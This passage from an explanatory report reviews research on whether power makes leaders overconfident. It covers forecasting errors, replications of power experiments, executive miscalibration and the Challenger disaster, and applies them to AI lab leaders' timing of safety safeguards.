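A smaller error can reverse the margin when the true dates are close together. If the safeguards need 4.5 years instead of 6, and the leader again underestimates the time to the capability by 10%, underestimating the time for the safeguards by more than 20% is enough.

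The formatting experiment gives a rough idea of how power could affect this calculation. A leader who forecast 44% of the true time for both dates, like the powerful students, would expect a margin of about −0.9 years. Someone who forecast 69% for both, like the powerless students, would expect about −1.4 years. The leader's estimate is further from the truth, but both would expect the safeguards to be late. If power affected only the forecast for safeguards, the leader would use 69% for the capability and 44% for the safeguards, and would expect the safeguards about a month early. If it affected only the forecast for the capability, the leader would expect a margin of −2.4 years, which is worse than the true margin. These percentages come from a nine-minute task, so they illustrate the arithmetic and do not predict how wrong a lab leader would be.

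Some safety work, such as testing the finished version before release, cannot start until the model exists. If that work takes *T* years after the capability arrives, the margin is −*T*, whatever the arrival date. Underestimating *T* makes the delay look shorter but cannot make the margin positive. A leader who expects a positive margin must believe that the company can prepare adequate safeguards in advance.

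### Whether leaders underestimate safety work more

The answer then depends on whether power, or anything else, shortens forecasts for safeguards more than forecasts for capabilities. One reason to expect a larger effect on safeguards is that safety work has fewer precedents. A lab that has trained many models can look up how long each one took, but it has no such record for safeguards against capabilities no model has yet had. Kahneman and Tversky give the date of an effective cure for leukaemia as an example of a forecast with few or no similar cases to draw on. Many lab leaders also know the problems they work on in detail and are intensely involved in them, which Kahneman and Tversky argue makes a problem seem unique and leads people to ignore even the comparisons they have.

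The lack of precedents may be less serious than it looks. Kahneman and Tversky point out that projects too different to compare by cost can often be compared by how far they went over budget. A lab could similarly check how late its earlier safety projects ran, even if none dealt with the same danger. This method is called reference-class forecasting, which bases a forecast on the results of similar projects.

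It is also harder to tell when safety work is finished than when a model has reached a capability, which a lab can define as a score on a test. Safeguards have to hold against attackers the company has not met yet, and each new way around them adds unplanned work. Planners who already overlook subtasks would overlook more of them in safety work. The underestimate can also go unnoticed, because a company that decides for itself what counts as adequate can meet its date by accepting weaker safeguards, and its forecast will then look accurate.

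If power narrows attention to the goal, the wording of the question may also affect a leader's forecast. A chief executive whose board asks when a new model can launch may focus on the launch and leave out much of the work on safeguards that must be finished first. If the board instead asks when the safeguards will be ready, they become the goal, and power should shorten her forecast about as much as it would for any other task. This is only a guess from Weick and Guinote's theory, since they did not test people with two competing goals.

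There are also reasons to expect the opposite. Weick and Guinote cite research showing that the keener people are to reach a goal, the more they underestimate the time it will take. A leader who cares most about building a powerful model might therefore underestimate the time needed for the capability more than the time needed for the safeguards, which would make the margin look worse than it is. Difficulty may also matter little. In the survey, two people rated the complexity of each student's assignment, and complexity had no detectable effect on the link between power and error.

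Leaders also forecast other people's work, and this may reverse the planning fallacy. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 observers information about students doing the computer assignment, including the students' own forecasts. The students expected to take 5.5 days and took 6.8, but the observers predicted 8.5. The observers were much more likely than the students to think about what might go wrong. A chief executive who came up through capability research, and still helps to plan it, might see safety research as an outsider and overestimate how long it will take. However, the observers had no stake in the assignment and had not promised anyone a date.

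### From coursework to years of research

The planning fallacy extends beyond students. Kahneman and Tversky cite a 1970 study by Kidd that found it in engineers' estimates for power station repairs. Buehler and colleagues describe the Sydney Opera House, which its planners expected to finish in 1963 for $7 million. A smaller version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million. Buehler and colleagues caution that promoters of large projects may deliberately give optimistic figures to win approval. The evidence that power makes the error worse is much narrower, since all of Weick and Guinote's participants were students at one British university.

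Coursework differs from safety research in ways that could make the effect larger or smaller. Students have written essays before and know they can finish one, whereas a research problem may have no solution. An essay also has a deadline set by someone else, which limits how late it can be. In the survey, students expected to finish writing nine days before the deadline but finished about four days before it. A research programme without a fixed deadline can run years late. But an executive, unlike the students, can put more people and computing power on a project that is falling behind. This might make the executive's early date for a capability come true, but it would help less with a safety problem that nobody yet knows how to solve.

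The stakes were also low. Weick and Guinote studied only tasks that had nothing to do with the participants' power. They suspect that the bias would be greater when a leader's own position depends on the result, but they left this for others to test.

Labs rarely rely on one person's guess, either. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes work by Buehler, Messervey and Griffin (2005) in which groups estimated how long a task would take. Group members tended to think about positives, such as their own and their teammates' skill at the task, and their estimates became more optimistic. A lab's official forecast could therefore be too early even if its leader had no unusual influence over it.

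Pezzo, Pezzo and Stone, in *The social implications of planning*, proposed that people also name early dates to make a good impression, and do so more after they have missed one. Buehler and colleagues found no sign of this among students, who were just as optimistic when they knew researchers would check their forecasts. But those students were not speaking to investors or competing for staff. A lab leader's early public date is better evidence of a planning error if it matches the leader's private estimates and spending plans.

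## How well the experimental findings hold up

Much of the evidence on power comes from small experiments, many of which used only a writing exercise to make people feel powerful. Later tests with more participants or stricter methods support some of the findings and weaken others. Power seems to make people more optimistic and more willing to take risks in some settings, but the effects are less reliable than they appeared in the early papers, and psychologists disagree about what causes them.

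### Recalculating the die experiment

The die-rolling experiment by Fast's team shows how much can depend on a few people. All 13 participants who had remembered being in power chose to roll, compared with 9 of the 13 in the baseline group. If remembering power made no difference, the 22 people who rolled and the 4 who did not should divide evenly, giving 11 and 2 in each group. The chi-square statistic measures how far the real numbers are from these expected ones:

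χ² = (13 − 11)²/11 + (9 − 11)²/11 + (0 − 2)²/2 + (4 − 2)²/2 ≈ 4.7

The published paper gives 6.54, which is probably the value for all three groups compared at once. The three-way comparison gives that value if 7 of the 12 people in the low-power group rolled, which fits the 58% that Rigoglioso reports.

A chi-square of 4.7 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03, but the approximation is unreliable when the expected numbers are as small as 2. An exact test counts the possible arrangements instead. There are 14,950 ways to choose which 4 of 26 people do not roll, and in 715 of them (4.8%) all four belong to the baseline group. Doubling that probability, to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction, gives a p-value of about 0.10, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. If one of the 13 powerful participants had let someone else roll, the p-value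 would have been 0.32.

The evidence for a difference between the high-power and low-power groups is stronger. If 7 of 12 low-power participants rolled, an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.015. So the experiment is reasonable evidence that remembering power and remembering powerlessness have different effects, but not that remembering power raises people's sense of control above its normal level. At an AI lab, the same gap could mean that the chief executive feels too much control or that a junior safety researcher feels too little.

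The measure is also indirect, since people may roll for fun. Langer's lottery studies have a similar weakness. As Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) describe, people who chose their own ticket were more reluctant to sell it than people who were given one, but the choosers might have hated the thought of it winning for somebody else.

Of 293 experiments on power published up to early 2015, 66% compared high power only with low power and had no neutral group. Another 16% compared high power only with a neutral group. In these, high power had an average effect of 0.51 standard deviations, compared with 0.37 in experiments with all three groups. Leaving out the low-power group may therefore make power look more influential than it is.

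### Giving people real power

Priming also leaves experiments open to demand effects. In *The problem of demand effects in power studies*, Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues (2021) compared priming with a method that gives people actual power without mentioning the word "power".

About half of the 1,632 online participants wrote about having power over someone or about someone having power over them. The rest took part in groups of seven, in which an allocator divided five lottery tickets among five receivers while an observer watched. Each ticket had a one-in-ten chance of winning a dollar. The allocators could not keep any tickets and earned the same as the observers, so the two roles differed in power but not in income. In a pretest, allocators rated their feeling of power at 5.24 out of 7 and observers at 2.56, a slightly bigger gap than the writing task produced.

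Khademi's team then measured risk-taking in three ways. Participants rated their own willingness to take risks from 1 to 7. They inflated ten virtual balloons, earning a point for each pump but losing the balloon's points if it burst. They also chose twenty times between a 50% chance of $7 and a fixed sum that rose from nothing to $4.75. The last two tasks paid real money.

Power raised people's ratings of their own risk-taking by 0.17 points (p = 0.04). It had no detectable effect on their lottery choices (p = 0.87) or on the balloon task, where powerful participants made 0.27 more pumps than the others' average of about 19 (p = 0.65).

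Power might have had the same tiny effect on all three measures. The increase of 0.17 points is about a tenth of a standard deviation, and the paid tasks could rule out only effects larger than about 0.12 standard deviations. The experiment therefore doesn't quite show that power changes what people say about risk but not what they do. It does provide evidence, at least for tasks like these, against an effect of around half a standard deviation, which is typical of the published literature on power.

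At the end of the study, Khademi's team asked participants what they thought it was about, first in an open question and then by having them pick from 18 possible relationships and state the direction. Before the risk tasks, some participants had also rated how powerful they felt, a common check that a manipulation has worked.

| How participants gained power | Guessed the hypothesis, open question | Guessed it, multiple choice |
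|---|---|---|
| Tickets, no rating of felt power | 0.5% | 7% |
| Tickets, with rating | 5% | 32% |
| Writing, no rating | 10% | 33% |
| Writing, with rating | 12% | 46% |

The true share of people who had worked out the hypothesis probably lies between the two columns, because some people may not bother to answer an open question fully, and a list of options can suggest an idea to people who had not considered it.

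The experiment shows that priming lets participants guess the hypothesis, but not that they changed their answers to fit it. The effect on self-described risk-taking was 0.05 points in the condition where the fewest people guessed the hypothesis and between 0.18 and 0.25 points in the other three. Demand effects would produce this pattern, but the differences could easily be due to chance.

Khademi and colleagues tested only risk-taking. A person could become overconfident in a forecast without becoming more willing to take risks, so their result does not directly contradict the experiments on certainty.

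### A different result in Poland

Another experiment that gave people real power had much larger effects. The preregistered second study in *The effect of state and trait power on financial risk-taking* divided 388 working adults in Poland into three groups. One group judged another person's attempt at a word puzzle and decided whether to reward it. The second group expected someone to judge their own attempt, and a neutral group had a puzzle to write that nobody would judge. Everyone then rated their optimism, invested an imaginary sum and chose between lotteries, earning points for prizes based on how their choices turned out.

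| Measure | Power | Neutral | No power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism (1 to 5) | 3.88 | 3.58 | 3.34 |
| Share put into stocks, first decision | 59% | 50% | 40% |
| Risky lottery choices (out of 10) | 6.43 | 5.24 | 4.39 |
| Perceived risk of first investment (0 to 100) | 60 | 57 | 62 |

These results are particularly useful because they include a neutral group. Compared with that group, power raised optimism and risk-taking, and lack of power lowered them. The differences in perceived risk were small enough to be due to chance.

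The researchers excluded 17 people whose lottery choices were irrational, and 15 of them came from the power group. Losing more people from one group can undo the benefit of random assignment, but here it probably did not create the result. Even if none of the 15 had made a risky choice, the power group would have averaged 5.7, still above the neutral group. The 15 would have needed to average about 1.2 on the five-point scale to erase the difference in optimism.

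A more serious objection is that the groups differed in more than power. Judging a puzzle is easier than writing one, and being asked to judge suggests the researchers trust your opinion. Either could make people more confident.

In the Polish experiment, the gap in lottery choices between the power and neutral groups was more than half a standard deviation. That is several times larger than any effect Khademi's experiment could have missed, so chance is unlikely to explain the disagreement. The kind of power may matter. Khademi's allocators handed out tickets to strangers, knowing only their age and gender, while the Polish participants assessed someone's work, which is closer to what a manager does. A chief executive has both kinds of power. But the experiments also differed in other ways, so comparing them can't show whether the kind of power caused the different results.

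Sekścińska, Rudzinska-Wojciechowska and Kusev, in *How decision-makers' sense and state of power*, used the same judging task with 359 adults but no neutral group. Participants in the powerful role made 5.78 risky lottery choices on average, compared with 5.00 for those without power. The role made no detectable difference to people who generally felt they had little power over others. If the same is true in companies, promotion may have the most effect on people who already felt powerful.

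### Repeating the priming experiments

Power priming has done poorly in several direct replications, although the ones below did not involve forecasts or estimates of risk. In *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015) tested whether feeling powerful improves people's aim. In the original golf experiment, participants who recalled having power made an average of 3.28 putts, against 2.28 for the others, an effect of about 0.7 standard deviations. When Cusack's team repeated it with 73 students, the averages were 4.25 and 4.05 out of eight. Across four experiments on motor skill with 603 participants, the estimated effect was 0.09 standard deviations, and the true effect could easily be zero. Adding the original data raised the estimate to 0.19.

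Golf has little to do with forecasting, but many experiments on power use the same writing task. The two original experiments had only 82 participants in total. Small experiments that find a large effect are easier to publish than those that find nothing, so the first published estimate is often too high. Some experiments in the studies of control and time estimates were just as small.

*Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"* also reports a failed replication. The original experiment, with 113 participants, found that both influence over others and freedom from their influence affected approach behaviour, the kind of behaviour that Keltner and colleagues expect power to encourage. The replication, with 295 participants, did not find those effects.

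Research on power posing is another reason for caution. A 2010 paper reported that standing or sitting in an expansive posture changed people's hormones and made them take more risks. According to Khademi and colleagues, later researchers found that posing made people say they felt more powerful, but did not affect their cortisol, risk-taking or anything else they measured. So making people feel powerful does not always change what they do.

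Defenders of priming argue that it works only under certain conditions. Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017), in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power*, proposed that someone who struggles to remember having power may conclude that they have little. They asked 97 people to remember having or lacking power, rate how confident and certain they felt from 1 to 7, and then rate how easily the memory had come to mind. Remembering power raised confidence by 0.56 points among people with average ease of recall. The effect was 1.17 points at one standard deviation above average ease and roughly zero at one standard deviation below.

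People who found the task easy might differ in other ways, such as having more power at work. Lammers and colleagues therefore varied the difficulty in their fourth experiment by asking for either two memories or eight. The effect on confidence again depended on how easy the task was.

This plausibly explains some failures, and it suggests that priming would work well on executives, who have plenty of memories of holding power. But most participants in the first experiment found the task easy. They rated its ease at about 5.75 out of 7 on average, and a rating one standard deviation below that was still about 5. If the effect disappears when remembering is still fairly easy, priming is easily disrupted. Lammers and colleagues also tested disobedience and willingness to break a speed limit, and priming had no detectable effect on either among people with average ease of recall. Their explanation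 also cannot account for the results of Khademi's lottery-ticket method, which did not require participants to remember anything.

### What a much larger body of data adds

The largest test so far of the theory that Keltner and colleagues proposed is *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), a meta-analysis led by Tyler Sabey, a management researcher at Arizona State University. It combines 1,712 effects from 813 samples with 269,534 participants, which makes it less vulnerable to chance than any one of the studies it includes. Sabey's team concluded that the evidence supports the theory well. They also found that power is more strongly connected with the approach side, such as attention to rewards and positive emotion, than with the inhibition side, such as attention to threats.

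If that is right, a powerful executive would mainly see the benefits of a release more vividly, and only secondarily overlook its dangers. This supports the general theory from which psychologists predicted overconfidence, but it is not direct evidence about overconfidence, because someone can pay close attention to rewards and still estimate them accurately.

Adding participants does not correct flaws that the studies share. If participants often guess what the experimenter expects, or if journals reject studies that find no effect, the average effect will be too high. Studies that measure the power people already have cannot separate cause from effect. In the Polish research, a survey of 328 adults found that those who felt more powerful tended to see less risk in investing, with a correlation of about −0.24. But when the same researchers assigned power at random, it did not lower people's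 perception of risk.

*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) avoided part of this problem by combining only studies of temporary feelings of power. Across 106 effects and 14,871 participants, it found no significant overall effect on prosocial behaviour, such as helping others. By contrast, *Why power makes people bolder*, a W. P. Carey School of Business article about Sabey's meta-analysis, reports that powerful people are more likely to help others, and also to be aggressive and take risks. Both findings could be true if helpful people tend to gain power, or if lasting power affects people differently from a few minutes of it.

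### Whether emotion explains the effects

Sabey's team found that power affects behaviour largely through emotion. This seems to contradict Fast (in two papers) and Weick and Guinote, who measured mood and found that it did not explain power's effects on control, certainty or time estimates.

The findings may conflict partly because the studies looked at different outcomes. Sabey's team wanted to explain behaviour, such as speaking up or holding back, while the earlier researchers mostly wanted to explain judgements. Feeling good could make an executive announce a release more boldly without changing her estimate of the danger.

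The earlier experiments may also have been too small to detect a role for emotion. With 30 people in each group, an experiment has only about a 12% chance of detecting a true difference in mood of 0.2 standard deviations. Finding no significant difference in a sample that small is weak evidence that none exists.

Which emotion researchers measure also matters. Fast's team compared how happy people were, but the positive emotions Sabey found among powerful people included pride and gratitude, according to the W. P. Carey School of Business. Pride in one's ability is much closer to overconfidence than general cheerfulness is. When Fast's team told powerful participants that they might not be competent, the participants' overconfidence disappeared. Hurt pride could explain this about as well as a reduced sense of power.

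Sabey's result has the same weakness as Fast's mediation test, because acting boldly without bad consequences can also make people feel good. Emotion probably contributes to bold behaviour, but it is still unclear whether it contributes to overconfident judgement.

Researchers also disagree about the role of optimism. Anderson and Galinsky concluded that powerful people take more risks because they see less danger. In the Polish experiment, powerful people took more risks while seeing about the same danger. Participants rated the danger only after choosing, so they may have misremembered it. But if the Polish result is right, a chief executive and a safety researcher could agree on the probability of a disaster and still disagree about whether to release a model, because the executive is more hopeful in general.

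### The strength of the evidence for each effect

The finding that power makes people more optimistic has the best support, though that support is moderate. Anderson and Galinsky found this effect with several methods, and the preregistered Polish experiment found it using real power and a neutral group. However, the Mongolian adaptation of Anderson and Galinsky's work had very different results. The Polish researchers measured general outlook, with statements such as "I see the positive side of things", rather than estimates of a particular danger. Power probably makes people more hopeful, but it is less certain that it makes them underestimate a specific risk, such as the chance that someone will misuse an AI model.

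The evidence that power increases certainty is weak to moderate. Its main strength is that Fast's participants bet money, so anyone who acted overconfident to please the experimenters risked losing it. Fast's team also found the effect both with assigned roles and with people's real power at work, so it does not depend only on priming. But these experiments came from one group of researchers, and Körner and colleagues found that power had little effect on people's belief that they understand how things work. Lammers and colleagues measured how confident people felt but did not compare that confidence with accuracy.

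The evidence on time estimates is weak but consistent. All four of Weick and Guinote's studies found effects in the same direction, and one of them gave students real influence over a decision. In their survey, the correlation between feeling powerful and making larger errors has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.08 to 0.34, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. However, a survey cannot show that power caused the errors, and the two experiments that compared forecasts with real completion times were very small.

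The illusion of control has the weakest support. The die experiment does not show a reliable difference between powerful people and the neutral group, and the students who expected to be managers may have had good reason to rate their control higher than the workers did. Other researchers have also questioned how robust the illusion is. These experiments give little reason to assume that power makes lab leaders think they can control what competitors or attackers will do, though it remains possible.

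## Overconfidence among chief executives outside AI

Participants in most experiments on power held it for a few minutes, while a chief executive can hold it for a decade and stake billions on a forecast. Economists have looked for overconfidence in executives' predictions, their personal investments and their companies' results. They have good evidence that many executives are overconfident, but much less evidence that this comes from power rather than from how companies choose whom to promote.

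### Finance chiefs and the stock market

The clearest measurements of overprecision come from a quarterly survey by Duke University. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) analysed 40 rounds of it, from June 2001 to March 2011. Senior finance executives, most of them chief financial officers, forecast the next year's return on the S&P 500 stock index. They also gave a low figure that they thought the return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. If they were well calibrated, the actual return would fall between the two figures 80% of the time. It fell between them in 36.3% of more than 13,300 forecasts.

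The number of forecasts makes this result look more certain than it is. Everyone in a given round was predicting the same return, so one crash could prove hundreds of people wrong. Ben-David's team accounted for this and estimated a standard error of about 8 percentage points, but the hit rate is still far below 80%. Even in the calm period from mid-2003 to late 2006, it was only 59%.

The width of the ranges is better evidence because it doesn't depend on what the market did next. The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide. From 1950 to 2011, the middle 80% of yearly returns covered 42.2 points, and only 3.4% of the finance chiefs gave a range wider than that.

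Poor arithmetic does not seem to explain the narrow ranges. In one round, the researchers asked respondents to work out, without a calculator, how many years it would take $1 to grow to $1 million if it doubled every year. About 54% came within a year of the right answer, 20. Those who were further off did not give noticeably narrower ranges for the stock market.

Executives might judge their own companies better than they judge the market, so the researchers also asked them for ranges for the returns on their company's own investments. The answers implied a standard deviation of about 5 points, while the return on capital at public companies had recently varied by about 36 points. Ben-David's team could not check how the projects turned out, but executives who gave narrow ranges for the market also tended to give narrow ranges for their own projects. This suggests that an AI lab leader's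 forecasts on questions that will be settled within a year could give a rough idea of how far to trust the leader's certainty about safeguards that are many years away.

Experience did little to correct the error. In *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020) extended the survey to 2017 and used 14,800 forecasts by identifiable executives. The hit rate was 31.5% over the whole period, and only 24.0% from the third quarter of 2011 onward. The average forecast return was 5.0%, the same as the average actual return, so the finance chiefs as a group were overprecise but not optimistic.

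When the return fell outside an executive's range, the executive widened the next range by an average of 2.0 points, from a width of 12.3. At that rate, the range would take about 14 misses to reach the 40.6 points that Boutros's team calculated from past returns. But executives responded less with each miss, widening their ranges by 3.0 points after the first and not at all by the ninth. The most overprecise quarter of executives widened theirs by 3% after a miss, compared with 24% for the least overprecise quarter.

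Boutros and colleagues explain this with a learning model in which people who start out very sure need more evidence to change their minds. The finance chiefs got clear feedback every year, but a lab leader forecasting when safeguards will be ready gets much less, so one missed date is unlikely to make an overprecise leader much more careful.

None of this shows that power narrowed the ranges. According to Ben-David and colleagues, the finance chiefs were about as overprecise as participants in similar experiments, most of whom were students. Finance chiefs at companies with sales above $500 million had a hit rate of 38.0%, compared with 34.2% at smaller companies. Those at the larger companies presumably controlled more money and people, so they should have had a lower hit rate if power causes overprecision. A Japanese study found a hit rate of 36.3% among chief executives, who outrank finance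 chiefs. These comparisons are rough, since large companies may have better analysts and the Japanese executives were predicting a different market, but they don't suggest that more power goes with narrower ranges.

### Chief executives who bet on their own companies

Survey answers have no financial consequences, so Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate studied how chief executives handled their own money. Companies often pay them partly in stock options, which let them buy shares at a fixed price for about ten years. If an executive can buy at $50 and the share price rises to $70, the option is 40% "in the money". Because she cannot sell the option itself and her career already depends on the company, it is usually prudent to exercise the option early, sell the shares and invest the money elsewhere. If she keeps waiting, she may be overestimating how much further the price will rise.

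*CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (Malmendier and Tate, 2004) studied the heads of 477 large American companies from 1980 to 1994. By one of its measures, chief executives were overconfident if they ever held an option until its final year, as 85 of 661 did. The typical option they held that long was 253% in the money, so they had passed up large profits.

The two economists expected such executives to invest more when their companies had cash, because an executive who thinks investors undervalue the company will not want to raise money by selling them new shares but will freely spend the company's own cash. The data fitted this prediction. Another measure classed executives as late exercisers if they repeatedly kept options that were at least 67% in the money. For every extra dollar of cash flow, these executives raised investment by about 23 cents more than their peers did.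 Under the final-year measure, the difference was about 50 cents among the companies that depended most on selling shares.

In *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, Malmendier and Tate (2007) then examined mergers at 394 of these companies. Late exercisers made at least one acquisition in 16% of their years in charge, compared with 11% for other chief executives. Investors also liked their deals less. Over the three days around an announcement, the buyer's shares fell by 0.90% relative to the market if its chief executive was a late exerciser and by 0.12% otherwise.

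Researchers disagree about whether late exercise measures overconfidence. Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina (2020), in *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, list other reasons for keeping an option. An executive may want to delay a tax bill, may not mind risk, or may know that the shares are undervalued. The board may also forbid the sale.

Malmendier and Tate answered most of these objections. Executives with inside knowledge should profit from waiting, but those who kept options past the 67% threshold beat the S&P 500 only 46% of the time. Wanting to delay taxes would not lead an executive to buy other companies. An executive who is comfortable with risk might buy more companies, but investors would have no obvious reason to dislike the deals.

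Bayat, in *Does CEOs Holding of Vested Options Measure Overconfidence*, rejects the measure on different grounds. Using standard statistics and machine learning, Bayat found that company and market conditions strongly influence when executives exercise their options, so some of those who exercise late are probably not overconfident. Random mislabelling would make the two groups look more alike, so it could not produce the difference in mergers. The more serious possibility is that the same conditions lead executives both to keep options and to buy companies. Malmendier and Tate tried to rule this out by controlling for past share returns and for merger waves within industries, and their result held.

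Kaplan and colleagues tested the measure against personality assessments of more than 2,600 candidates for management jobs, which a consulting firm had based on four-hour interviews. Of the candidates, 67 later ran public companies, and nine of the 67 were late exercisers. The nine had scored lower on listening, openness to criticism and analytical skill, among other things, and psychologists have linked similar weaknesses to overconfidence. Nine people is a very small group, but the result gives the measure some support.

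Even if the measure is sound, it captures a different error from the one in the Duke survey. Late exercise is a sign that an executive overestimates the company's returns. An overprecise executive, who expects small swings in the share price, has less reason to keep options, because they are worth more when the price might swing widely. The measure would also work badly for the founder of an AI lab, who may hold on to shares to keep control of the company.

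The link between late option exercise and power is weak. In the merger study, Malmendier and Tate controlled for power by recording whether the chief executive was also chairman and president. This left the effect of late exercise largely unchanged, so late exercise is not just another sign of power. But controlling for power cannot show whether power makes people exercise late. Tenure is slightly more informative. If years in charge made executives overconfident, those with longer tenure should be more likely to keep their options, but the correlation between tenure and the merger study's version of the 67% measure was −0.01.

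### Power and extreme results

In *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*, Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2005) measured power directly, but looked at company performance instead of executives' beliefs. They studied 336 large American companies from 1992 to 1999 and treated a chief executive as more powerful if they had founded the company, were the only manager on the board, or also held the other top titles.

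They combined these signs of power into an index and compared the top fifth of companies with the bottom fifth. Average monthly stock returns, adjusted for the market, varied twice as much among companies with powerful chief executives (a standard deviation of 1.4% compared with 0.7%), and both the best and the worst performers had powerful leaders. Of the signs of power, being a founder had the largest effect. In a typical month, a company's return differed by about 6.5 percentage points from the return expected given the market's, and having a founder in charge added about 1.2 points to that difference. Holding several titles had no clear effect of its own.

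Cause and effect could run the other way, since founders may be more common in volatile businesses. Adams and colleagues controlled for industry, size and age, ran further tests, and concluded that their results were consistent with power causing the variation.

Their explanation does not require anyone to be overconfident. Some errors of judgement cancel out when several people decide together, but nothing offsets the errors of someone who decides alone, whether that person is too hopeful or too gloomy.

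This could greatly affect a decision to release an AI model. Suppose a lab should release a model only if the risk of serious harm is below 4%, and the true risk is 6%. The chief executive's estimates are right on average, but they have a standard deviation of 2 points. If she decides alone, she will estimate the risk at below 4%, and wrongly release the model, about 16% of the time. If she averages her estimate with those of three equally good colleagues whose errors are independent of hers and each other's, the standard deviation falls to 2/√4, or 1 point, and the chance of a wrong release falls to about 2%. But people at the same company share data and assumptions, so their errors will probably be correlated. If the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.5, the chance of a wrong release is about 10%.

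A lab with a dominant leader could therefore make dangerous mistakes more often, even if power had no effect on the leader's judgement. It could also hold back safe models more often. For an investor with shares in many companies, the good and bad results may balance out, but one lab's excessive caution would not make up for another's catastrophic release.

If power made chief executives much too optimistic, their companies should also do worse on average. Adams's team found no consistent pattern like this. Founders' companies earned a return on assets about 1.7 points higher than others. However, the sample included only companies that were among America's 500 largest in 1998, so it left out founders who had already failed. Companies whose chief executive was the only manager on the board had lower returns on assets but higher market values.

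Zheng, a researcher at Oxford's Saïd Business School, is more positive about powerful chief executives. Boards were less likely to dismiss these executives in uncertain times, and the executives performed better without being paid more. Zheng suggests that they may act faster and be more willing to share information with the board. But neither Zheng nor Adams's team compared executives' forecasts with what happened, so their results concern risk and performance, not the accuracy of executives' beliefs.

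### How overconfident people reach the top

Selection alone could explain why executives are overconfident, even if power doesn't make them so. In Goel and Thakor's (2008) model, as Ben-David and colleagues summarise it, overconfident managers take a lot of risk and end up either at the top or out of a job, while the others end up in the middle ranks.

For example, suppose ten equally able managers compete for one promotion. Eight choose projects that are certain to earn $10 million. The other two underestimate risk and choose projects with an even chance of earning $20 million or nothing. The company promotes whoever earns the most. At least one of the two gambles will succeed 75% of the time, so one of the two managers who underestimate risk will win the promotion 75% of the time, although they are only a fifth of the candidates. The company favors them unintentionally, because it can see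 what the managers earned but not the risks they took.

Confidence can also help someone rise before there are any results to judge. Anderson, Brion and colleagues (2012), in *A Status-Enhancement Account of Overconfidence*, found that overconfident people gained higher status in groups because others thought them more competent. In one of their studies, business students picked out the names and events they recognised from a list that included invented ones. Those who claimed to know more of the invented ones tended to have higher status in their project groups at the end of the term.

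People may even want leaders who take risks. In *No Guts, No Glory?* (van Kleef, Heerdink and colleagues, 2021), participants associated risk with leaders and safety with followers. In a survey around Israel's September 2019 election, voters were more likely to support politicians they saw as risk-takers. Two further studies found that people were willing to back risk-takers as leaders when their group was competing with another, but not when the groups were cooperating. If investors and employees react the same way, an AI lab racing its rivals may be especially likely to choose a bold leader, though a bold leader is not necessarily overconfident.

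Kaplan's team used interviews from a consulting firm that usually assessed candidates before they became chief executives. The late exercisers already differed from the others at that point, which suggests that at least part of what late exercise measures comes from a person's character and not from running a public company. It doesn't show that companies prefer overconfident people. The late exercisers had lower scores for general ability, and candidates for chief executive scored higher on ability than candidates for finance chief, so promotion on ability alone would tend to work against late exercisers.

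In a simple comparison of leaders with employees, an effect of age could also be mistaken for an effect of power, because senior people are usually older than their staff. In the Duke survey, finance chiefs aged 60 or over were about 0.28 standard deviations more overprecise about ten-year returns than the youngest ones, although there was no clear difference for one-year returns.

### Following people through promotion

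To separate selection from the effect of power, researchers would need to measure the same people before and after promotion, and compare them with candidates who narrowly missed the job. Each person would regularly give 80% ranges for events that nobody at the company can influence. The results might look like this:

| Hit rate for 80% ranges (invented figures) | Before the decision | After the decision | Change |
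|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates who got the job | 50% | 38% | −12 points |
| Candidates who narrowly missed it | 58% | 55% | −3 points |

Here, the successful candidates' hit rate was already 8 points lower than the other group's before promotion, which is the effect of selection. It then fell by 9 points more than the other group's, which is an estimate of the effect of promotion. A researcher who saw only the final 17-point gap might attribute all of it to power.

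Comparing promoted managers with those passed over would be imperfect, because losing a promotion may shake someone's confidence and so make the winners look more overconfident. A third group of managers who were never candidates would help detect this. Promotion also brings other changes that could affect confidence, such as new information, higher pay and a staff who may filter bad news. To isolate the effect of power, researchers could compare new chief executives whose boards can easily overrule them with those whose boards cannot.

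The experiments on power cannot show how years in office change a person, and none of the field studies above does, although some collected part of the necessary data. Boutros and colleagues had repeated forecasts from the same people, more than 400 of whom answered at least nine times, but they studied how executives reacted to being wrong, not to being promoted. Kaplan's team followed candidates into the top job, but had no direct rating of their overconfidence and did not compare it before and after they took the job.

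Ben-David and colleagues traced when finance chiefs joined their companies. Investment rose more after a company hired someone who was overprecise about ten-year returns, but not after it hired someone who was overprecise about one-year returns. They acknowledge that they could not show that the new executive caused the increase. A company that already planned to expand might have looked for a confident person to finance it.

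### The space shuttle

The space shuttle is a rare case in which managers and engineers gave very different estimates of the same danger. Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the lower ones from management. If the managers' figure had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day and expected to lose one about every 270 years.

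Before Challenger's last flight, shuttles had flown 24 times without a loss. This was very weak evidence for the managers' view. If each flight has an independent chance *p* of disaster, the probability of 24 safe flights is (1 − *p*)²⁴.

| Chance of losing a shuttle on each flight | Probability of 24 safe flights | Probability of 24 safe flights, then a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.79 | 0.0079 |
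| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9998 | 0.00001 |

The 24 safe flights were only 1.27 times as likely under the managers' estimate as under the engineers'. Someone who first thought the two estimates equally plausible should have ended up 56% confident in the managers'. It would have taken about 230 safe flights in a row to make the managers' estimate ten times as plausible as the engineers'. After the loss on the 25th flight, the whole record was nearly 800 times as likely under the engineers' estimate as under the managers'. By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

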